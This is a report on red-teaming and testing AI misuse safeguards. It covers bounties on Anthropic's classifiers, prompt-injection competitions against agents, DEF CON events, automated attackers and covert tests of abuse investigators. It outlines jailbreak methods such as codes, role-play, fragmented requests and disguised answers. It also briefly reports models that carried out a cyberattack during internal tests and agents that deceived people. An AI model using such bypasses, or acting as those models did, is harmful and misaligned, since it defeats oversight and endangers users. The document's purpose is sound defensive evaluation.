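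1. The assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. The safeguards, together with the developer's response to new jailbreaks, keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place and working.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

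*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

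The red team's results affect the model through *p*(*t*). The model assumes that safeguards change only how long it takes a novice to get answers, not what he asks for. If he makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. The red team estimates *E*(*r*), the extra time he would need to get past the safeguards *r* times. With safeguards, he reaches the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

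For instance, suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests to have a 4% chance of success, and makes five requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes him 20 days. If getting past the safeguards 100 times adds 30 days, he needs 50. If only a fifth of the people who would persist for 20 days would persist for 50, the safeguards have prevented 80% of them from reaching that 4% chance.

To measure *E*(*r*), Clymer and colleagues ask for testers who are more capable on average than novice attackers, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums when they succeed. If experts need 30 days, novices will presumably need at least as long, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. A red team with only a novice's skills and time might give a more realistic figure, but relying on it would be risky, because a novice who finds an expert's jailbreak online no longer needs an expert's skill.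 For the same reason, the testers keep working after the product's release, when they can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the black market with a novice's budget.

If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer responding within a month would have acted in time. A real developer would need its own numbers, which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge would be highly uncertain.

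A universal jailbreak would remove most of the extra time. If a novice could find one in six hours, as UK AISI's experts did for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, *E*(100) in the example above would fall from 30 days to less than one, and the safeguards would deter almost nobody. A novice without the experts' advantages would need much longer. But a developer whose safeguards experts can break that quickly would have to base its safety case on the difference between novices and experts, and on how well its bans work, instead of on how long its safeguards withstand experts.

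Clymer and colleagues say this kind of argument is hard to make when there are many routes to the harm, when a few requests are enough, or when the harm happens too quickly for the developer to respond. Fraud has all three problems. For example, a scammer can use a single convincing text message to empty a parent's bank account the same day.

### Known methods and new ones

Critics object that emulation can find only the failures that known attackers exploit. Defenders can reply that most attackers use known methods, and there is now some data on this.

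All of the 13,873 malicious actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted techniques already in ATT&CK, but this is less impressive because they had selected accounts with enough detail to map. The more informative finding is that the most common techniques hardly changed between March 2025 and March 2026. In both halves of the year, the median attacker used AI for 16 techniques, so a profile written in the summer would still have described many of the attackers caught that winter. However, the attackers became more dangerous. The share that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

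Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes an annual report on data breaches, worked with Anthropic on a similar analysis. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. theCUBE Research appears to apply the figure only to observations of attackers developing malware.

These figures are seriously biased because they cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and someone with a new method is more likely to escape notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues that partly avoids this problem, because it examined 100 web pages that had apparently fooled an AI phishing detector. The scammers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. But a phishing detector is a much simpler defence than the safeguards around a chatbot.

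The data also mostly describe what attackers did to their victims, but a developer needs to know how the attackers got past its safeguards. If a hacker used a new jailbreak to get help with a twenty-year-old break-in technique, ATT&CK would record only the old technique. We have much less evidence about the jailbreaks themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than computed ones like GCG's, which suggests that most attackers borrow simple methods. GTG-1002 also used known methods when it gave a false identity and divided up its tasks.

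When attackers do invent something, others can copy it quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic believed that GTG-1002's campaign was the first documented cyberattack that AI had carried out at scale and largely without human intervention. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and free software provided much of what they needed. It warns that its published cases aren't typical misuse. Still, a developer that emulated GTG-1002 as soon as Anthropic described it would have practised against a method that spread over the following months. With only the records available in August 2025, the same developer would have had no reason to include that method.

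The share of attackers who use a new method is also a poor guide to the harm they do. GTG-1002 was one group among hundreds of banned attackers, and it broke into government agencies.

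## Simulation: attackers who choose their own methods

A red team that copies a known attacker can use only methods that somebody has already recorded. In an adversary simulation, the red team gets only a goal, such as five hundred usable texts for a family-impersonation fraud, and chooses its own methods.

This should reveal weaknesses the developer doesn't know about, because outsiders have different experience and suspicions. They can also reach the goal by any route, including through parts of the service that nobody regarded as a safeguard. Suppose a service's input classifier reads typed messages but not the text in uploaded photographs. A tester working through a list of typed prompts will never notice this gap, but one who is paid for obtaining the fraudulent texts by any method may well try a photograph.

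### Free methods, but a known test

Secureworks' version of this format also keeps the exercise secret from the blue team. Most published AI examples are bug bounties and prize competitions, which let attackers choose their methods but are not secret. The developers know about them because they sponsor the event, help set the goals or provide access.

Often nobody is defending the system during a red-teaming event. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the company's safeguards against jailbreaks, describes a week in which the public could attack them. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged to give participants a fixed target. The company says that in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and repair any weakness it found. An event like this therefore measures how well automatic safeguards withstand inventive attackers, but it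 doesn't test whether investigators would notice those attackers.

### Bounties on one company's safeguards

Before opening its classifiers to the public, Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The group included university professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 actively participated over two months. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours in total, but the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400.

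The participants knew how Anthropic had arranged the safeguards. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could use any technique to get answers. An answer counted if an automated grader judged that it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer. Payment rose with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, up to $15,000. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

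None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. Nine contained jailbreaks that got answers to more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, none got answers to more than five. The result is less impressive because the prototype was so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

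The bounty also exposed a fault that Anthropic hadn't asked anyone to look for. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the company traced it to a programming error. After the output classifier had flagged an answer, the software could still send the user up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). A test of the classifier alone would have missed the problem, because the classifier worked correctly. Collaborative exercises can also find such faults, as when UK AISI found unmoderated routes through OpenAI's products.

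The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants could read the newly published paper on the classifiers' design. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them using a universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included known kinds of attack such as codes, role-play and substituting harmless words for the names of chemicals.

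The demonstration took fewer hours than the bounty and still produced a universal jailbreak. This doesn't prove that the public were better attackers than the invited group, because the questions were different and the demonstration's automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. As Anthropic points out, a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. But the result is a good reason not to treat thousands of unsuccessful hours as proof that no universal jailbreak exists. (A later company post, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, but it came from the demonstration.)

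The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also exposes a gap in the defenses. Anthropic chose this goal because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with most of the steps, though the bounty also paid for partial success. Anthropic's standard is reasonable for weapons, but Willison's is better for fraud, because a criminal may need only one good answer.

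### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack, found in further testing, that the original design handled badly. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request among harmless-looking pieces of text and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Both exploited the split between one classifier that read the input and another that read only the output. Government testers had used similar tricks in their joint exercises with Anthropic.

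These attacks make the model's answers worse, which makes them less useful to the attacker. Two examples reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues still took the attacks seriously, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that somebody could find a version that degrades the answers less.

Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. To reduce computation, it then used a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check what the small one flagged. In the final version, the first check uses the model's internal activations. Human red-teamers attacked each system in turn through a bounty with a top payment of between $25,000 and $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability"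 whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
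| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final version is probably better than the first, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If it had been no better, testers making 198,000 independent queries would have had about a 12% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. Comparisons with the earlier systems are also less reliable because Anthropic changed the payment rules and half of the questions before testing the last two systems, and gave those testers sample questions with the grading criteria.

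Participants found four jailbreaks that got the first system to answer all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one for the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none for the last two systems. However, Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who looked only at the bounty results would have believed this version had none. The bounty may also have missed universal jailbreaks for the final version, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

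### Competitions with many targets

A bounty on one company's product can't show whether other companies' products have the same weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition with 22 models from several developers. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as access to medical records or an online shop. In each of 44 scenarios, participants tried to make an agent break a specific rule, for example by disclosing another patient's records. They chose their own methods but didn't know which company's model they were attacking.

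Almost 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model eventually broke every kind of rule the organisers had set. AI judges assessed each submission first, and participants could appeal their decisions to experts at the UK and US government institutes.

Attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The 5.7% figure is more relevant to misuse, where the attacker is the user.

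The organisers had listed every forbidden outcome, so the competition could hardly reveal a new type of harm, but it did reveal weaknesses that different companies' models shared. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on the others. One template, into which an attacker could insert almost any request, worked on 45% to 58% of the forbidden behaviours for each of three Google models, and on 33% for models from Cohere and Meta. A developer that tested only its own model might have thought that no other model had the same weakness.

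*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition organised by the same security company, Gray Swan. The competition lasted three weeks, with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful by hiding instructions in an email, file or web page. In most scenarios the agent also had to conceal the action from the user in its final reply. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

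Participants could read the conversation in which the agent would receive their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. This holds for what attackers know, but a more skilled or better-paid group might still have done better. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

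Gray Swan has continued to run the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, in which participants attack agents running in the software that surrounds them in real products. Reflection calls this the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. Using production software is an improvement because infrastructure bugs can be effective jailbreaks, as Cunningham and colleagues found, and a simulated environment won't contain a product's bugs.

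Some contests can't reveal unknown weaknesses, because the organisers design the weaknesses themselves. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day event with 11 puzzles that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 217 active players, about 98% solved the introductory puzzle but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. This is evidence that layers slow people down, at least in puzzles, but we can't tell from it what the players would have found in a system that wasn't designed for them to break.

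### Letting participants define the failure

The organisers of the Generative Red Team events at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, specified less. In 2023, working with the White House, they asked participants to find single prompts that would produce unwanted output from several models. In 2024, they used one model and asked for documented reports of its flaws. As CSET (2024) explains, participants had to show that the model departed from its model card, the document describing how it should behave. Because a model's answers vary randomly, they also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad answers.

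A report with repeated trials can reveal a pattern that the developer may be able to correct, while a single bad answer shows only that a language model can fail, which is rarely new information. The broad goal also mattered, because participants could challenge any promise in the model card.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports on OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and its separate filter, WildGuard. In the model card, the organisers deliberately promised more than any model could deliver. They gave participants little direction beyond requiring that a flaw be important, be supported by the evidence and contradict the documentation. They paid $7,400 of a possible $10,000.

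One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card described OLMo as supporting all common uses, which could include legal advice. The researcher then showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. Nobody had listed this as a failure to look for. The judges changed the model card to rule out legal advice, which warns responsible users but does not stop the model from giving it.

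The judges discovered another fault while processing reports. They had expected WildGuard to block harmful requests, but when it flagged one, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. The participants' jailbreaks exposed this arrangement to the judges, although the participants didn't know about it.

Most participants nevertheless tried to get past the filter, as might be expected of hackers at a hacking conference. Few looked for harmless answers that contradicted the model card. An open goal makes unexpected findings possible, but people with similar backgrounds tend to search in similar places.

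OpenAI tried a more direct approach in August 2025, offering $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported vulnerabilities in two open-weight models. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) welcomes the invitation to outsiders but criticises the scope. OpenAI was interested in areas such as hidden motives, improper use of tools and models that detect they are being tested, but gave much less attention to sexual images of children, misinformation and users' unhealthy attachments to chatbots. Weedon also found it unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them.

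Her criticism points to a drawback of paying for novelty. If everybody knows that a chatbot helps with fake charity raffles and nobody has fixed it, another demonstration earns nothing. The prize is therefore well designed for finding unknown weaknesses, but not for measuring how serious the known ones are.

### What the prizes reward

Payment strongly affected what participants looked for at DEF CON. Many early reports contained one successful jailbreak and no evidence of a pattern. To keep these participants interested, the judges introduced $50 payments for striking single prompts and kept $500 payments for systematic flaws. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and the judges stopped the $50 payments at the end of the first day.

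The small payments still did some good. A security engineer who began with single prompts was annoyed when these stopped earning money, but after several discussions with the judges he learned to document general failures. He won two $500 payments and another $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he wouldn't have persisted without both the early payments and the later, stricter rule. They recommend a limited reward for single examples and a much larger one for systematic findings.

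A payment threshold also gives participants no financial reason to improve an attack that already meets it. In the bounty on Anthropic's prototype, an answer with half of an unrestricted model's detail earned as much as a complete one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks if given a reason to continue. The later bounties addressed this with a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the detail, higher payments for universal jailbreaks and lower ones for narrow attacks. Participants also had to document how they developed each attack.

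Participants can also attack the grader instead of the safeguards. In the most successful reports from the prototype bounty, participants mainly either reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless or got the model to write so much that its answer happened to include many of the details on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues conclude that many high-scoring answers would have helped a criminal much less than their scores suggest. The bounty therefore overstated the damage these jailbreaks could do, and it may also have understated what participants could have achieved, since some spent their time on the grader.

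Competitions often reward quantity and speed. The 2025 agent competition gave prizes for the most successful attacks, the fastest ones and the first against a particular target. Someone who finds a working template therefore has an incentive to reuse it on the next model and scenario before trying anything else. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants in their competition could adapt successful attacks in this way, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. For both reasons, thousands of successful attacks may rely on a much smaller number of distinct methods.

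The same prizes give people a reason to keep a method secret. A participant might save it for the next round, hide it from a rival, or decide that a criminal would pay more than the organiser. It is hard to know how often this happens, because withheld jailbreaks go unreported. When a bounty ends with no report of a universal jailbreak, the developer can't be certain that nobody found one. The people who sign up for a bounty also differ from the people it is meant to guard against. Anthropic selected its invited group partly for good ethical judgement, which is sensible but means the group can't be representative of real criminals.

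Finally, the rules determine which harms can appear in the results, and under its rules Anthropic paid only for answers about weapons. Even among its ten questions, only four reports included an answer to the hardest, while more than 30 included an answer to the easiest. A developer who chose ten questions like the easiest would have judged the same classifiers to be much less effective. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

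### Programs as attackers

Programs can make far more attempts than people, and prize money doesn't influence them. Whether they can replace human attackers in a simulation depends on how freely they can choose their methods. *AutoRISE* (2026) distinguishes programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt from those that build and use a library of strategies. Its own attacker goes further by having an AI coding agent edit the attacking program itself. The agent can add new stages or send different targets down different routes. This is closer to a human tester's freedom, because the agent can change how it searches as well as what it sends. OpenAI's attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), improves through self-play, in which models train by competing against each other.

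The direct comparisons with people are older and not entirely fair. People beat automated attacks in Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment and in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, where a single run of the search program competed with many people's attempts. Neither comparison shows how a program that can redesign its own attacks would do against the same number of people with the same number of attempts. Attacking programs and the models that run them have probably improved since.

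The strongest attackers combine human judgment with automated tools. Some participants in the bounty on Anthropic's prototype used other language models to develop their attacks, and the experts who broke the two-stage classifiers used automated tools. A person can notice that an odd refusal is worth pursuing, and a program can then try a thousand variations overnight. A team that works this way is a better test of how a developer's safeguards would hold up against a capable attacker than people or programs alone.

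Choosing the goal is harder to automate. CSET points out that a testing framework can't determine which flaws its users should look for. Feffer and colleagues reviewed earlier exercises and found that instructions for attacking programs typically assign a role and a harmful goal, and often add that ethical limits don't apply. Someone still has to write that goal. A program instructed to extract answers about weapons may find an effective new jailbreak, but it won't report that the chatbot gives bad legal advice.

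A developer could give a program a broader instruction, such as to find anything that contradicts the model card. Judging the results would then become the difficult part, because an automated attacker improves by scoring its attempts, and it is hard to write a scoring rule for a failure that nobody has imagined. At DEF CON, people assessed the 200 reports, often had to use their own judgement about what counted as harm, and consulted legal experts when they lacked the expertise themselves. A program that searched as broadly could produce 200 reports in an hour, and people would still have to decide which ones mattered.

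## Unannounced tests of live AI services

In a covert test of a live service, the investigators work their normal shifts without knowing that some of the accounts they see belong to testers. The sponsors of bounties and competitions, by contrast, know to expect attacks.

### What the company can measure

The chatbot company could lend twenty accounts to testers who play the family-impersonation ring, without telling any of its investigators. This would test whether anyone notices the ring, how soon, which layer of the safeguards detects it, and what the staff do next.

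The delay in responding can matter more than the final outcome. Suppose an automated system flags account 3 at 10:20 on Monday, and an investigator opens the case on Thursday and bans the account an hour later. The ban comes too late for a parent who sent money on Tuesday.

The company can work out what to repair if it knows which layer noticed the ring. Suppose the investigators ban only three of the twenty accounts. If the automated system flagged eighteen and the investigators dismissed fifteen of those as a greeting-card business, the investigators need better guidance. If the system flagged only three and the investigators banned them all, the problem is in the automated system.

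The response can also go wrong after detection. An investigator might ban account 3 but never look for the nineteen accounts linked to it, leaving most of the ring free to continue. Or she might ban everyone who asks for a message from a daughter, including many users who are writing to their own parents. To catch the second mistake, the company could add a few harmless accounts to the test and check that the investigators leave them alone.

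### Running the test safely

NIST requires senior management's permission, and the control group should get it in writing before the testers open their first account, because the testers will soon look like criminals. The document should state who is taking part, what they may request, when the test ends and who can stop it.

The control group needs a signal to stop the testers at once, for example if they obtain something dangerous. It needs a second signal to let the investigators know that the attack is authorised, in case one of them is about to call the police or ban real customers wrongly linked to the ring. Someone in the control group therefore has to be reachable whenever the investigators are working. A senior manager in the investigators' department would be a good choice because she would hear about an escalation early, but she would have to hide the test from them for four weeks.

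The control group also has to identify the test accounts afterwards. A visible label would reveal the test, so the group can keep a sealed list of the account numbers and the time of each request. When the test ends, the group compares the list with the logs and case files, lifts any bans, and removes the test traffic from the company's abuse statistics and training data.

Providers may delete the logs before anyone reviews the test. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while people use them, reports that OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for 30 days. A review that began a week after a four-week test would be missing the logs from the first few days. Google's Vertex AI service, on its standard terms, keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. The accounts the classifier misses matter most in a covert test,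 but they might leave no such log. Testers should therefore keep their own timed transcripts.

Finally, the test has to stay inside the company's own service, because its managers can't give permission on anyone else's behalf. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* describes other safety tests in which AI agents hacked a website and tricked real people online. People affected by a test they don't know about can't distinguish it from an attack, so they have to respond as if it were one.

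### The missing company results

No AI company appears to have published a covert test of its own abuse investigators. Some may run such tests privately. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish the results, since criminals could use them to estimate how long they could operate before being caught.

Companies instead publish cases of misuse that they caught. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes case studies of several covert influence operations. Readers of such reports can't tell how much misuse the company missed. In a covert test, the company knows how many accounts were misusing the service because it set them up.

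Published cases may also omit which layer of defence worked. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), an outside study of surveillance misuse, discusses OpenAI's disclosure of Operation Peer Review. The disclosure shows that the company can disrupt this kind of misuse but, according to the study, gives little detail on whether content classifiers worked. OpenAI's investigators might have started from a classifier's flag, an outside tip or a lucky search, and each would imply something different about the service's defences.

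OpenAI also observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. A real fraud ring leaves traces elsewhere that can lead to its discovery, but covert testers never send their texts, so no parent complains and no phone company passes on a warning. A covert test of a chatbot may therefore understate how often its owner catches real fraud.

### Undercover tests by outsiders

Campaign groups and journalists have tested live services by posing as ordinary users. These tests don't meet NIST's definition because the companies didn't authorise them, but they show how services treat accounts that look genuine.

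In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers on ChatGPT. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then provided detailed, personalised plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury. CCDH repeated its questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) states that the harmful instructions appeared within minutes.

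In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN ran a broader test, described in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots and worked through 18 scenarios in which the user was planning violence, such as a school shooting, a political assassination or the bombing of a synagogue. They used accounts in the United States and Ireland, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website.

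Across all ten services, the chatbots gave actionable help in roughly 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test.

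CCDH was mainly testing the models' answers, and Engadget's account doesn't mention whether any company flagged, restricted or banned the accounts. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said in IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* that the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". That is a reasonable standard for a model, but it doesn't address what should happen to a user who spends an evening asking about school maps and rifles. A chatbot that refused every time would have passed even if nobody at the company followed up.

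Refusals can also be misleading. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" before it gave detailed advice about rifles. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* recommends that companies look for answers that combine refusal language with practical instructions, because overall refusal rates may not reveal them. A monitoring system that counted such an answer as a refusal could underestimate what the user had obtained.

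Only one outside test seems to have examined detection directly, and it was very small. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains how the company alerts parents when a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. OpenAI's systems flag the conversation, a small team of specially trained people reviews it, and the company contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that the company may also notify a parent if it bans a linked teen account. The security company Bitdefender reports that OpenAI tries to reach parents within a few hours once a reviewer confirms the concern.

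Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, describes testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents with a linked teen account. She repeatedly used explicit language that, by her account, OpenAI says should prompt an alert, but none arrived. The automated system may have missed the messages, or a reviewer may have read them and decided that they showed no acute distress. The reviewer may also have guessed that the teenager was an adult running a test. Nelson could see only whether an alert arrived, whereas a control group inside OpenAI could have looked up where the process stopped. She wrote the article for BrightCanary, a parental-monitoring company that benefits if parents distrust ChatGPT's alerts.

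*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a test in which an automated toolkit built several hundred thousand prompts from known jailbreak components and ran them against four models. FAR.AI calculated what an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $24 for cyberattacks and $58 for all the areas tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

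FAR.AI describes an attacker who tries several models as racing to find a weak one before security staff detect him. It doesn't say in its announcement whether anyone noticed its own prompts. If a company had banned the account early on, an attacker would have needed replacement accounts and more time, and $24 might be far too low. If nobody would have noticed, $24 is about right, and the company is also failing to detect attacks.

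### How much twenty accounts can show

Suppose the chatbot company's twenty accounts run for four weeks and nobody flags any of them. If *d* is the true chance of detecting such an account, the chance of missing all twenty is (1 − *d*)^20. The 95% upper bound on *d* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The company can therefore be fairly confident that it catches at most about one in seven such accounts. This upper limit depends on how many accounts were in the test.

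| Independent accounts, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Nelson's test belongs in the top row. She tried repeatedly, but on only one account, so the system could still alert parents in most cases. But twenty accounts are plenty to show that detection is poor, and a company doesn't need to know whether it catches 10% or 1% of fraud rings before it starts fixing the problem.

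Mixed results are harder to use. If the investigators catch ten of the twenty accounts, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Even if they had caught only five in the previous test, the increase would be weak evidence that detection had improved, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 19% of the time if nothing had changed.

All of these figures are valid only if the accounts are independent, and the accounts in a fraud ring usually aren't. An investigator who finds one may find the rest by following the links, and a classifier that misclassifies one request will probably misclassify nineteen similar ones. In an extreme case, the twenty accounts might form four groups of five, with the company catching either all or none of each group. It would then have four observations instead of twenty, and the upper bound would rise from 14% to 53%.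 A company that wants a reliable figure should use several small rings with different testers and habits, and count rings instead of accounts.

### What the tests cost

Unannounced tests take investigators' time away from real accounts. Losing a few hours is probably acceptable in a fraud test. The lost time is more worrying when testers pose as teenagers in distress, because OpenAI describes the people who review those conversations as a small team. Fifty invented crises in one evening could delay the alert about a real one. A control group can limit the number of test accounts and call off the test if the review queue grows, but outsiders can't see the queue.

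Unannounced tests also contaminate the company's data. A developer that trains its classifiers on flagged conversations may train them on how testers imagine criminals behave. The control group can use its sealed list to remove its own accounts, but the company can't remove a campaign group's accounts without knowing which they were. Outside testers could hand over their account names when they finish. If the logs still existed, the company could then also check whether its staff had noticed those accounts, so the test would cover detection as well as the model's answers.

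The damage to trust is harder to repair. An investigator who spends three days on a case and then learns that the criminal was a colleague may feel that her managers set a trap for her. Worse, she may assume that the next case is another test and work on it less urgently. It would help to tell staff that covert tests happen occasionally, without saying when, and to keep the results out of performance reviews.

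Outsiders also risk losing their accounts. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibit "platform abuse", which often includes breaching guardrails and getting around bans. A guide to red teaming from Indicator, by a writer who built an adversarial testing team at Google, warns that people who test a tool without the developer's knowledge may get kicked off the service. It also tells them to keep notes, limit who can see anything they post, and never create illegal material.

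Experience supports the warning. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generator company, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was documenting what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on his credit cards and email addresses made it hard for him to return.

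Longpre and colleagues also describe effects on researchers who still have their accounts. Some choose safer topics, or share their findings only with close contacts, because they don't know what a company will tolerate. This evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who had decided to do the work anyway, so it leaves out those who gave up before starting, who may be the most affected.

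Published discussion of the legal risk mostly concerns American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act permits lawsuits over bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. It is uncertain whether either law covers a jailbreak. But Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

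### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments for companies, one of which is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's disclosure rules. The rules would require researchers to test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and usually keep dangerous details confidential for about 90 days. Under the proposal, the company must not be the only judge of good faith, a role Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves at the time.

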